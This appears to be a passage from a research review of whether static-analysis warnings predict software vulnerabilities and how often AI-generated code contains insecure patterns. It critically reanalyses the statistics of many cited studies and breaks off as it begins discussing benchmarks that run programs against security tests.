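Sometimes the vulnerability report comes first and the warnings change afterwards. Warnings in Squirrelmail, a program for reading email in a browser, fell sharply when its developers rewrote its input handling. They changed again when the developers fixed a vulnerability that already had a CVE number, then stayed constant while the program kept growing. Reports can therefore affect warnings as well as the reverse, and a correlation alone would not distinguish the two.

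Many projects also have too few releases to follow over time. Mitropoulos and colleagues scanned 115,214 releases of 17,505 Java projects and found no simple rule for how the number of security warnings changes as a project develops. At least half of the projects had three releases or fewer, so each of those had at most two changes to study. Mitropoulos and colleagues did not compare the warnings with CVEs.

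For *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), GitHub ran the same version of CodeQL, with the same rules, on every change to several thousand popular projects over five years. A line written in 2020 was as likely to trigger an alert as one written in 2016. GitHub concluded that a new line was also just as likely to introduce a vulnerability, but that follows only if alerts are a good proxy for vulnerabilities, which GitHub assumed but did not test. The accuracy of an unchanged scanner can also change over time, as Tang and colleagues found when the 2021 release of CodeQL became much less accurate on code from 2024.

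### The surge of 2026

The share of flaws that people find is now changing quickly. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November 2026. The website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

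Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes "a majority of what we're seeing" to the use of AI to search for flaws. The world's software is unlikely to have become twice as vulnerable in a year, though developers may also have introduced more flaws than before. Much of it is old code that people are now examining more closely. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes a mid-year forecast in which FIRST, an association of security teams, attributes the rise to both AI and structural changes in reporting.

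The timing of a project's CVEs can depend more on paperwork than on code. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that about 23,000 findings from Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI, had led to only 126 published CVEs by late July. By 9 November, VulnCheck attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic. Most of the findings had still not become CVEs, so the affected projects could receive many more even if their code doesn't change.

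AI may be changing how many flaws people report, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that it is measurably changing the types of vulnerabilities that researchers discover. If AI systems find flaws that static analysers usually fail to detect, such as missing permission checks, the link between warnings and CVEs could weaken even where it used to hold.

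### Are attackers a better guide?

Since CVE counts depend heavily on researchers, one could instead count only the vulnerabilities that attackers have used. This number has grown more slowly. VulnCheck counted 884 for 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026) and 495 for the first half of 2026, which is about 12% more than half the 2025 total.

VulnCheck publishes two versions of the exploited share. The first counts vulnerabilities of any age that newly showed evidence of exploitation in a period, and divides by the number of CVEs published in that period. Using CVE.ICU's total for 2025, that is 884 ÷ 48,150, or about 1.8%. The second counts only vulnerabilities with a 2025 CVE number, which made up 47.7% of the 884, or about 420. That is roughly 0.9% of the year's CVEs, which matches VulnCheck's statement that attackers exploited 1% of them by the end of the year.

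By the first measure, the share was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, and Cornelißen reports that it was still about 1.4% in November. If so, attackers had used about 1,400 vulnerabilities by the time the CVE count passed 100,000, which would mean about 900 in four and a half months, after 495 in the first six. Either exploitation sped up sharply in the second half of the year, or the November figure repeats the one from the middle of the year.

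Exploitation does seem to have increased. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds.

Attackers seem to exploit flaws that AI discovers about as often as other flaws. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered CVEs, or 1.3%, compared with a general rate of 1.4%. Many of these flaws were probably discovered recently, though, so attackers may have had less time to use them.

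Exploitation is closer to actual harm than a CVE is, but it is a poor outcome for testing whether warnings predict anything about a single project. Attackers prefer widely used software, so popularity would distort this measure too. With 884 cases in a year across all software, nearly every project has none, so researchers would have to follow a very large number of projects to find enough cases. A study of particular files or changes can at least draw on the many CVEs that nobody has exploited.

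Even forecasts of the total number of CVEs failed in 2026, though the total should be much easier to forecast than the number for one project. At mid-year, FIRST's forecasters found the volume running 46% above their original forecast and expected roughly 66,000 CVEs for the year, but the count passed 100,000 with seven weeks left.

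## Can warnings show reviewers which files and changes to check first?

Warnings can help reviewers decide where to look first, but the benefit in the most direct test was small. Researchers took code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities and calculated how much of the code in the changed functions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a vulnerable function. The average was 25% when the reviewer went through the files alphabetically and about 22% with the best ordering by warnings. The researchers did not check whether sorting the functions by length would have worked as well.

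### A poor detector can be a useful sorter

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. A scanner flags half of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the others:

| | Vulnerable | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 990 | 1,040 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,910 | 8,960 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 50 ÷ 1,040, or 4.8%. The base rate is 1%, so the lift is 4.8% ÷ 1%, or 4.8. A reviewer with time for 1,040 functions would find 50 vulnerable ones by reading those the scanner flagged, and about 10 by picking at random.

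The scanner is much less useful to someone who has to find every vulnerability, because the other 50 are scattered among 8,960 functions that it did not flag.

The example also treats all functions as equal work, although a reviewer's time depends more on the number of lines. Flagged functions are probably longer than average. If they were 4.8 times as long, they would contain half of the program's code (10.4% × 4.8 ≈ 50%). The reviewer would then read half the code to find half the vulnerable functions, which is no better than chance. Measured by lines,

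lift = recall ÷ share of the code that is in flagged functions.

That gives 4.8 if the flagged functions are of average length, 2.4 if they are twice as long, and 1 if they are 4.8 times as long.

### Models that rank code by risk

Researchers train a vulnerability prediction model on files, functions or changes that they have already labelled as vulnerable or not. They describe each item by features such as size, complexity, churn (how much developers have changed the code), past flaws and sometimes warnings. The model learns which features tend to accompany vulnerabilities and uses them to rank code outside the training data. Researchers then score the model by how many vulnerable items appear near the top of its ranking.

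In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues (2007) built Vulture, an early model for the browser project Mozilla. They divided the code into 10,452 components, most of them one or two files, and found that security fixes had changed 424 of them (4.1%). Vulture's features were the files a component imports or the functions it calls, rather than warnings. These were chosen because some jobs, such as running scripts from web pages, seem riskier than others. Trained on two thirds of the components and tested on the rest, Vulture found about 45% of the vulnerable ones with a precision of about 65%, a lift of 16 over the 4.1% base rate.

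Neuhaus and colleagues also scored the ranking itself, by looking at the 30 components that Vulture put at the top:

score = vulnerabilities in Vulture's top 30 ÷ vulnerabilities in the best possible 30.

The average score was 82% when the model used function calls. The paper overstates this as finding 82% of all vulnerabilities. Each test set had about 141 vulnerable components, so 30 selected components could not have covered them all.

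The training and test components came from the same date, so the test did not show that Vulture could predict future vulnerabilities. A little evidence that it could comes from Saarland University, where several of the researchers worked. The university later listed ten components that Vulture had ranked highest and reported that five had since needed security fixes. With only ten components, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from 19% to 81%, but even the lower end is well above the 4% base rate.

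A list of previously fixed components might have done almost as well. Neuhaus and colleagues report that by late July 2007, new advisories had led to fixes in 149 components, 81 of which were among the 424 that had needed a fix before. If the number of components had barely changed, about 19% of the previously fixed components needed another fix, compared with 0.7% of the rest, and the list would have had a lift of about 13. These figures suggest that past vulnerabilities are a useful predictor, although Neuhaus and colleagues argue that they are a poor one because most of the vulnerable components had been the subject of only one security advisory.

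Vulnerability fixes can be worth checking because they can introduce new vulnerabilities. Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, started from at most 400 vulnerability fixes in the image program ImageMagick and identified 81 cases where this had happened. If each case involved a different fix, that is at least one fix in five. In one case, developers enlarged an area of memory to prevent writes past its end, but it was still too small for some images, and the flaw remained for 313 days.

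*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) tested many features as predictors of vulnerable binaries in Windows Vista, but did not test warnings. How often engineers had edited a binary correlated most closely with its number of vulnerabilities, at 0.29, followed by its number of lines, at 0.28. Models built on such features found at best about a fifth of the vulnerable binaries. The ten binaries the models ranked highest were more useful, since between 42% and 62% of them were vulnerable, depending on the features used. But even a correct prediction can leave a reviewer with too much code to read, because a binary is a complete program or library.

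In *Predicting Attack-prone Components with Source Code Static Analyzers*, Gegick argued for using warnings to predict which components are prone to attack, because the flaws one technique finds may indicate where others remain, and fixing flaws early is cheaper. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a model that Gegick and others built for a large Cisco system, which ranked components by security warnings, churn, size and faults found in inspections. The top 18.6% of components held 75.6% of the vulnerabilities, about four times the share expected from a random selection. Because the model combined warnings with other measures, this result does not show how much the warnings contributed.

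A signal can also help reviewers decide what to leave until last. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) describes a trial that selected the Windows 8 binaries that appeared in crash records.

| Signal | Share of components or binaries selected | Share of vulnerabilities or vulnerable components found | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulture's predictions, Mozilla | 2.8% | 45% | 16 |
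| Earlier security fixes, Mozilla | 4.1% | 54% | 13 |
| Warnings, churn, size and inspection faults, Cisco | 18.6% | 75.6% | 4.1 |
| Crash records, Windows 8 | 48.4% | 94.6% | 2.0 |

The crash records have the lowest lift, but no method that selects 48.4% of the binaries can have a lift above 2.1. A reviewer who used them could leave about half of the binaries until later, and those binaries contained about 5% of the known vulnerabilities. The lifts in the table therefore shouldn't be used to rank the methods, and they aren't adjusted for how much code the selected items contained.

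### Design smells and the size of a class

Sultana, Codabux and Williams (2020), in *Examining the Relationship of Code and Architectural Smells with Software Vulnerabilities*, studied signs of badly organised code instead of security smells. One such sign is the "God Class", a class (a unit of code in Java) that does too much of the program's work. They compared classes with and without reported vulnerabilities in the web server Tomcat, the web-service framework CXF and Android.

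All 293 vulnerable classes had at least one smell, but so did 97% of the 215,779 others. A class with a smell was therefore only about 1.03 times as likely as the average class to be vulnerable. The paper gives an odds ratio of 16.58, which sounds far more impressive. An odds ratio divides the odds of being vulnerable with a smell by the odds without one. No vulnerable class lacked a smell, so the calculation involves dividing by zero. The published figure is what one gets from a common workaround, which adds half a class to each of the four groups:

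(293.5 × 5,926.5) ÷ (0.5 × 209,853.5) ≈ 16.58.

So few classes are free of smells that the figure depends heavily on that added half. The statistical tests also seem to count many of the same classes again in each version of a program, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

The number of smells in a class distinguished vulnerable classes from others better than whether the class had any smells. In Tomcat, vulnerable classes averaged 32 smells and other classes about 7. But longer classes have more room for smells, and some smells, such as Large Class and Long Method, are signs of length. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for class size. If the vulnerable classes were four or five times as long as the others, that alone could explain the difference.

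A God Class need not contain any insecure operation, so these results provide little evidence about whether a hard-coded password or an unencrypted download predicts a vulnerability. They are still a reason for caution about security warnings. If smells unrelated to security are several times as common in vulnerable code, a similar result for security warnings could also be due to code size.

### What is left after removing size

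Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2021), in *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?*, dealt with size by using warning density. They ran PMD, a general-purpose scanner for Java, on every file in every version of 23 open-source projects. They also had a carefully checked set of 1,723 bugs. For each bug, at least three of four people had agreed on which lines fixed it. Trautsch and colleagues then calculated, for each file that a developer changed,

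difference = warning density of the file − warning density of the whole project at that time.

Just before a developer introduced a bug into a file, the file typically had about 30 fewer warnings per thousand lines than the project as a whole. This doesn't mean that warnings are a sign of safety, because files that developers changed without introducing a bug had about 44 fewer. Warning density in these projects fell over the years, and files that developers were still working on tended to have fewer warnings than the rest, whether or not they introduced a bug.

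It is therefore fairer to compare changed files with each other, and in that comparison the files with new bugs had only slightly more warnings. Trautsch and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 if two groups do not differ and 1 if every member of one exceeds every member of the other. It was 0.05 with all 314 of PMD's rules and 0.10 with a default set of 49. A delta of 0.10 means that if one picked a bug-introducing change and another change at random, the file with the bug would have the higher relative warning density about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

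The study looked at bugs in general, few of which are likely to be vulnerabilities, and many of PMD's rules concern readability and style. A scanner with well-chosen security rules might do better at predicting vulnerabilities. Still, the study shows that much of the link between warnings and flaws can disappear after controlling for code size and which files developers are working on.

### Warnings in changes that introduced vulnerabilities

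In *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review* (2024), Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues tested the security warnings a reviewer could use when a developer submits a change. They collected 815 changes that had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities with CVE entries in 92 C and C++ projects. In 697 of the changes, they could identify the vulnerable functions, which they took to be the ones developers changed again in the fix. They then ran five free scanners.

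Flawfinder flagged at least one vulnerable function in 52% of the 697 changes, and CodeQL did so in 46%. All five scanners together reached 78%. When only warnings of the same broad type as the vulnerability were counted, Flawfinder's share fell to 38% and CodeQL's to 11%.

The researchers read a sample of 400 warnings in vulnerable functions and judged 76% of them irrelevant to the vulnerability. Only 7% identified both the right line and the right problem, and 17% identified only one of the two. A reviewer who checked only the flagged lines would usually miss the flaw, so the warnings are more useful as a reason to read the whole function.

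To measure the effort saved, Charoenwet and colleagues ranked the changed functions by number of warnings, warning density or severity. They assumed a reviewer would read 25% of the lines, and compared these rankings with going through the files alphabetically. The table shows some of the relative changes. Precision is the share of the functions read that were vulnerable, and recall is the share of the vulnerable functions that the reviewer reached.

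| Scanner and order | Precision | Recall | Code read before the first vulnerable function |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, by number | +12.1% | −4.7% | −2.5% |
| CodeQL, by density | +11.0% | +3.4% | −13.3% |
| CodeChecker, by density | +8.1% | +5.7% | −10.3% |
| Flawfinder, by number | +9.9% | −8.6% | +7.9% |
| Flawfinder, by density | +2.5% | −0.4% | −4.2% |

These are relative changes, so the 13.3% saving means reading about 21.7% of the code instead of 25%. For a change of median size, whose changed functions total 531 lines, a reviewer would read about 18 fewer lines. The 5.7% gain in recall is also emphasized in the paper's summary, but none of the recall figures is marked as statistically significant in the results.

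Flawfinder had the highest detection rate, but sorting by its number of warnings made reviewers read more code before they reached a vulnerable function. It also flags many functions that aren't vulnerable, so its warnings are less useful for deciding where to start.

Function length may explain why sorting by warning density usually worked better than sorting by the number of warnings. Sorting by number tends to put long functions first, and a few of those can use up all the lines the reviewer has time to read. The paper's averages imply that the vulnerable functions were also fairly long, at about 150 lines compared with fewer than 100 for changed functions in general. The only baseline was alphabetical order, so the results don't show whether warnings add anything beyond sorting by length or by past security fixes.

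The study also cannot show whether warnings help reviewers choose which changes to check first. Every change in it had contributed to a vulnerability, so the study tested only whether warnings pointed to the right function in a change already known to be bad. In an ordinary project, most changes are probably harmless, and scanners would give warnings in many of them too.

### Labels that flatter a model

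A prediction model can score well in a study but be less useful to reviewers if the study's examples are unlike real work. A common difference is the proportion of examples that the model is meant to find. In *Detecting Security Fixes in Open-Source Repositories using Static Code Analyzers*, Fehrer, Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues (2021) used features that included PMD's warnings to recognise changes that fix vulnerabilities. Individually, the features did not differ significantly between fixes and other changes, but a model that combined them did about as well as the best existing method. Roughly half of the 1,821 changes in the study were fixes, whereas fixes are rare in real projects.

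A model that recognised 80% of fixes and wrongly flagged 20% of other changes would have a precision of 80% in a sample where half the changes were fixes. Its precision would fall to about 4% if only one change in 100 were a fix.

Labels can also be wrong or come from the wrong point in the code's history. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, explain that researchers typically find a security fix and label the functions it changed as vulnerable. But developers often tidy unrelated code in the same change, so some of those functions were never vulnerable. A model trained on such labels could score well partly by recognising code that developers often edit.

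The usual method also takes the code as it was just before the fix, perhaps years after somebody introduced the flaw and after many other edits. A reviewer needs to recognise the flaw when it first appears. When Qi and colleagues tested six detectors, those trained only on code from just before a fix did much worse on vulnerabilities in their original form. Adding early versions to the training data improved the results. Scores from tests on code from just before a fix therefore probably overstate how much a detector would help someone reviewing new changes.

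Finding the change that introduced a flaw is difficult too. The standard method, an algorithm called SZZ, finds the earlier change that last touched the lines a fix deleted or altered. Qi and colleagues give an example from ksmbd, a file-sharing service for Linux, in which a value used in a calculation could be too small. The developers fixed this by adding a condition to an existing check. SZZ identifies the change that added the check as the source, although the flaw lay in how later code used the value. The basic algorithm also fails when a fix only adds lines, because there are no deleted or altered lines to trace.

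Charoenwet and colleagues studied changes from a collection built with SZZ. They kept only changes to files that the fix also modified, but some of those changes may still not have contributed to the vulnerability. Warnings in such changes would still count for or against the scanners, and it is hard to say whether that made the scanners look better or worse.

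## How common are insecure patterns in AI-generated code?

Security tools flag between about 2% and 70% of AI-generated code, depending mainly on what researchers ask the AI to write and how they count. The low figure is the share of commits flagged in established open-source software, and the high figure is the share of short programs flagged when the prompts were chosen to bring out flaws. In the largest comparison with human code, code from older models usually had more warnings in Python and Java, and the results for C were mixed. All these results are based on tool warnings, and the researchers did not confirm that an attacker could exploit the flagged code.

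### Prompts that invite a flaw

The first widely cited figure dates from 2021, when Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggests code as a programmer types. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports that Pearce's team gave Copilot 89 scenarios based on the weaknesses MITRE considers most dangerous, and found about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs vulnerable. That version of Copilot is obsolete, but researchers still use the same method of choosing tasks that have a well-known insecure solution and measuring how often a model produces it.

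Such tests are useful for comparing models because flaws appear often enough to measure. They are a poor guide to how common flaws are in AI-generated code in general, because some requests, such as one for a function that sorts a list, don't involve a database query that could contain an SQL injection vulnerability.

The most quoted figure, that 45% of AI-generated code is insecure, comes from Veracode, a company that sells code scanners. It is based on an average pass rate of 55% in Veracode's test. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) describes the test as 80 curated tasks in which a model could choose a secure or an insecure method. The tasks cover four programming languages and four kinds of vulnerability. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%.

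The average depends heavily on which four kinds Veracode picked. In Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), the pass rate for cross-site scripting is only 15%. If all four kinds count equally, the other three must average

(4 × 56% − 15%) ÷ 3 ≈ 70%.

The same models would have had a failure rate of 85% if the test had covered only cross-site scripting, and about 30% if the test had left it out.

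Figures from tests like this are often cited without context. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (Konala, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states that studies have found vulnerabilities in 45% to 62% of AI-generated code, but doesn't mention how the tasks were chosen.

### Ordinary requests for whole applications

Andročec's own experiment is closer to everyday use. Two coding agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5, built web applications in JavaScript, Python and PHP from 100 specifications. Each agent built every application twice, once from an ordinary request and once with a paragraph of security requirements added. Several scanners examined the code, and other tools probed the running applications. With ordinary requests, both agents averaged about 20 findings per application. Adding the security requirements cut findings by about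 a third.

A count of 20 findings is weak evidence of danger. The simplest group of specifications, which includes a page that greets visitors by name and stores nothing, still averaged 14 findings across both kinds of request. About three in five findings overall were informational or low-severity, and many concerned missing security settings.

The 200 applications built from ordinary requests had 301 high-severity findings. Of these, 198 were known vulnerabilities in libraries that the agents chose but other people wrote. The other 103 were in code the agents wrote. That is about one for every two applications, compared with 20 per application when all findings are counted.

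The choice of tools also affected the results. Source code scanners reported about seven findings per application in JavaScript and Python but only 0.6 in PHP. The specialised PHP scanner found four problems in 60 applications, and no tool checked the PHP libraries for known vulnerabilities. Tests of the running applications used the same tools for all three languages and found about 11 problems per application in each. Andročec therefore does not claim that PHP is safer, and considers total findings meaningful only for comparing applications checked with the same tools.

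### Finding AI-generated code in public repositories

Researchers who study public repositories have to infer which code is AI-generated, and each method misses some AI-generated code or includes some human-written code. Researchers who generate the code themselves don't have this problem.

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used programmers' comments to identify AI-generated files. In February 2024 they searched GitHub for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" and "with GitHub Copilot" and collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, most of them credited to ChatGPT. They dropped 586 in which the phrase was not in a comment. CodeQL reported at least one problem with a CWE number in 12.1% of the remaining 7,117 files.

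Programmers who credit ChatGPT in a comment are probably not typical. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that their sample leans towards students and less experienced developers, and about 61% of the repositories had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Some matches may not be AI-generated, since a comment such as "use ChatGPT to summarise the article" could describe what a program does. The researchers checked a sample of the search results by hand but give no error rate. They also treated everything after the comment as the AI's work, although the first security-relevant finding was typically 43 lines below it, where a person may have written the code.

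A finding can also have a CWE number without being a security problem, because the catalogue includes untidy programming, such as giving a value to a variable that the program never uses. That mistake made up 136 of the 238 findings in Copilot's Python files. The 12.1% figure is the share of files with at least one finding that could be linked to the catalogue, although Schreiber and Tippe call all of these files vulnerable.

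*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) used a more reliable trace, the name that many coding assistants leave in the Git metadata recorded with each commit. The researchers found 302,579 such commits from five assistants (Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects with at least 100 stars. They scanned the changed files before and after each commit, and counted a warning only if it was new and on a changed line. This ties warnings to the AI's work far better than scanning whole files. They used Semgrep to check for security problems and two other tools to check for errors and untidy code.

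Of the 484,366 new issues, 4.7% concerned security. This share depends on how many style rules the researchers switched on. Without the issues that Liu and colleagues class as code smells, it would have been 44% for the same code. A more useful figure is that 5,142 commits, or 1.7% of the total, introduced at least one security issue.

Two rules, one for unsafe file paths and one for unsafe format strings, produced 59% of the security issues. Flagged code could be harmless as written. In one project, Copilot wrote a line that passes a command to the operating system in a way that can allow injection, but the command was a fixed string. Liu and colleagues count the warning because a later change might add outside input. In a Microsoft project, Copilot put a user-supplied table name directly into an SQL query, which looks much more dangerous.

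To check their method, two of the researchers reviewed 100 commits and confirmed the AI label on all but one, whose repository had disappeared. However, they checked the labels against the same metadata that had produced them, so the result doesn't show how much of each commit the AI wrote. They also judged about 86% of a sample of 99 issues to be real. A random sample of that size would contain only about five security issues, too few to estimate Semgrep's precision reliably.

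Metadata misses code that someone pasted from a chat window, so the remaining commits in a repository include some AI-generated code and are a poor human baseline. According to *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), a 2026 study by Mao and colleagues tried to recognise AI-generated code by combining simple rules with a language model. Any code that such a method misclassifies ends up in the wrong group in a comparison of AI-generated and human-written code.

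### What a fair comparison with human code requires

In a fair comparison, people and AI systems would do the same tasks with the same knowledge of the surrounding project, submit their code at the same stage, and have it checked by the same scanner. Researchers would also test whether the code works, because a function that does only part of its job has fewer places where insecure patterns can appear.

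Most of the studies above don't compare AI-generated code with human-written code. Improta and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison. They took 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects and had three AI models each write their own version from the function's description. They then scanned every version with Semgrep. The table shows the share of functions with at least one security finding.

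| Language | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. All of these models are now well behind the best.

In Java, every model had at least twice the human rate. DeepSeek-Coder had by far the highest rate, but 62% of its findings concerned leftover debugging code or sensitive information in log files. In C, human-written code had more high-severity findings (13,565) than code from any of the models (5,941 to 11,491), mostly because of buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of an area of memory.

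The size of the Python gap depends on which findings are counted. The OpenAI model's functions had 1.6 times as many findings as the human-written ones. But just over half of the findings in the human-written functions were one type, a missing check for unusual conditions, which Semgrep mostly rates as informational. Without that type, the ratio is 3.1.

Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms cancel out because the same scanner checked both human and AI code. That holds only if the scanner is equally accurate on both, which it may not be. A programmer working on a large project might run a system command through the project's own helper function, which no Semgrep rule matches. A model that sees only a description of the function it has to write would be more likely to call the operating system directly, which does match a rule. Both versions could be equally risky. This might explain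 part of why Semgrep reported 13,419 command injection findings in the OpenAI model's Python code and 2,243 in the human code.

The human functions also came from published projects, where developers had a chance to correct them, while the AI functions were first drafts. Nobody tested whether the AI versions worked. In C, 16% of Qwen's outputs were empty or malformed, and Semgrep can't find flaws in code it can't parse. The models' training data probably also included some of the human functions, which would make the two sets more alike and narrow the gap.

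Konala and colleagues asked 16 AI models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, to write an Ansible role (a reusable set of instructions for configuring infrastructure) that installs the web server Tomcat. The prompts didn't mention security. The researchers compared the results with 119 roles that people had published for the same server, using their own scoring system, which rates security from 0 to 1, rather than counting warnings.

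Only one model, Perplexity's Sonar, scored above the overall average of 0.634. Konala and colleagues conclude that AI-generated roles consistently did worse than human ones, but the gap was small. Their figures imply averages of about 0.60 for the models and 0.64 for people. Each model wrote only one role, so a second attempt might have changed the ranking.

The researchers inspected the 16 AI-generated roles by hand and found security smells in all of them. None used Ansible's tool for protecting passwords, and six did not set file permissions. The paper gives no matching counts for the human-written roles, so these smells may be just as common there. The human-written roles were not a high standard for comparison. When the team later checked them against a published list of 21 security settings for Tomcat, the best role met five (23.8%).

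A controlled trial can compare people who use AI with people who don't, which is closer to the choice a company faces. Schreiber and Tippe describe two such studies. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group and were more confident in it, but Sandoval and colleagues found that people with an assistant did better. Both studies used early assistants. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, a review of 24 studies by Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), also found both improvements and risks, depending on the prompt, the task description and the developer's expertise.

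### How the unit changes the rate

Even with identical code, a study that counts applications will report a higher rate than one that counts functions, simply because applications are longer. Suppose that a scanner gives one warning per 1,000 lines on average, scattered at random. The chance that a piece of code with *L* lines has at least one is

1 − e^(−*L*/1000).

That is 1% for a function of 10 lines, 10% for a commit of 100 lines and 95% for an application of 3,000 lines.

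Warnings tend to cluster in the same files, so a total can make a problem look more widespread than it is. The files Schreiber and Tippe analyzed had 4,241 CWE-numbered findings, or 0.6 per file. If these had been scattered at random, about 45% of the files would have had at least one. Only 12% did, and those files had about five each on average.

Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, had four Claude models write Python programs from 26 prompts aimed at nine kinds of weakness, then scanned the first drafts with CodeQL and Bandit. The table compares these results with those of the other studies that report the share of AI-generated code with insecure patterns.

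| Study | What the AI wrote | Unit | Share with a security finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surikov | Python programs, from prompts aimed at nine weaknesses | First draft | 46% to 69%, depending on the model |
| Veracode | Code in four languages, from tasks aimed at four weaknesses | Task | 44% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | Files that credit an AI tool in a comment | File | 12% |
| Improta and colleagues | Functions, from ordinary descriptions | Function | 6% to 20%, depending on the model and language |
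| Liu and colleagues | Changes to established projects | Commit | 1.7% |

The two highest rates come from the two studies with prompts that make flaws likely. Commits have the lowest rate even though many are probably longer than a single function, perhaps partly because Liu and colleagues counted only new warnings on changed lines. Developers may also have corrected some of the AI's mistakes before committing the code.

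Warning density adjusts for code length, but the result depends on how researchers calculate it. Schreiber and Tippe report one CWE-numbered finding per 1,739 lines in Copilot's Python code and one per 399 lines in ChatGPT's, and conclude that Copilot did better. Dividing their total lines by their total findings gives one per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, which reverses the ranking. They may have averaged the figures for individual files instead, which would give a short file as much weight as a long one.

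The choice of unit can also decide whether people or AI look safer. In C, Qwen's functions had 36% fewer findings than the human ones. But Improta and colleagues found that AI-generated functions were roughly half as long, so the ratio of findings per line would be about

0.64 ÷ 0.5 ≈ 1.3.

By that measure, Qwen's code had about 30% more findings than human code. The rate per function is more relevant to someone who needs code for a particular task, and the rate per line is more relevant to someone reviewing a given amount of code. Neither rate is much use if the shorter function doesn't perform the task.

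### Do newer models have fewer findings?

The evidence does not show steady improvement. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts the average pass rate at 56% across four rounds of tests and more than 100 models, and describes progress as stalled. But if the average pools all the models, the 11 new ones could hardly change it. The best of the 11, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time, while six others scored between 50% and 53%. If each model attempted each of the 80 tasks once, a score of 68% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

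Surikov's test is a cleaner comparison, because all four models received the same prompts 20 times each:

| Model | First drafts with no finding | Average findings per draft |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4% | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.9% | 1.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.8% | 1.44 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.6% | 2.03 |

Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Repeating the prompts makes the averages steadier, but there were only 26 prompts, so a different selection might have ranked the models differently. The figures are also not adjusted for program length.

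Improta and colleagues compared code from Opus 4.8 with human code on 600 of their tasks. Semgrep reported a security problem in 30.2% of the Opus 4.8 functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clearest in Python, where the rates were 28.0% and 15.5%. Semgrep reported high-severity problems in 15 of the 200 Python functions from Opus 4.8 and three of the human ones. The difference in Java was small enough to be due to chance, and the difference in C was at the edge of statistical significance. Opus 4.8's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so length explains little of the difference in those languages.

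The choice of tasks probably explains some of it. The researchers took the 600 tasks from those on which at least two of the three older models had each produced several findings, with at least one type in common. They did not require the human version to have any findings. If Opus 4.8 tends to produce some of the same findings as the older models, these tasks would make it look worse relative to people than ordinary tasks would. The tasks also seem harder for people, since the human rate for Python was 15.5% here and 5.6% in the full collection.

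The test also cannot be used to compare Opus 4.8 with the older models, because its tasks were selected based on those models' failures. To show whether rates are falling, researchers would need to give each new generation of models the same set of ordinary tasks. None of these studies tested the newer models that have already replaced Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

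## Does AI-generated code that passes a scan also withstand attack?

AI-generated code that passes a scan often does not withstand attack. In the largest comparison of scans and attacks on the same AI-generated programs, four scanners flagged 15% of the working programs that failed a security test and 12% of those that passed. A clean scan therefore barely changed the odds that a program was insecure. Few studies have made this comparison, and most of the code in the largest one came from small models that are much weaker than the best ones.

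### Running the program instead of reading it

The prevalence figures for AI-generated code come mostly from counting scanner warnings. Some newer benchmarks instead run each program through functional tests, which check that it does its job, and security tests, which give it hostile input and check whether that causes harm, such as exposing a private file. A program has to pass both, because one that does nothing could pass the security tests.

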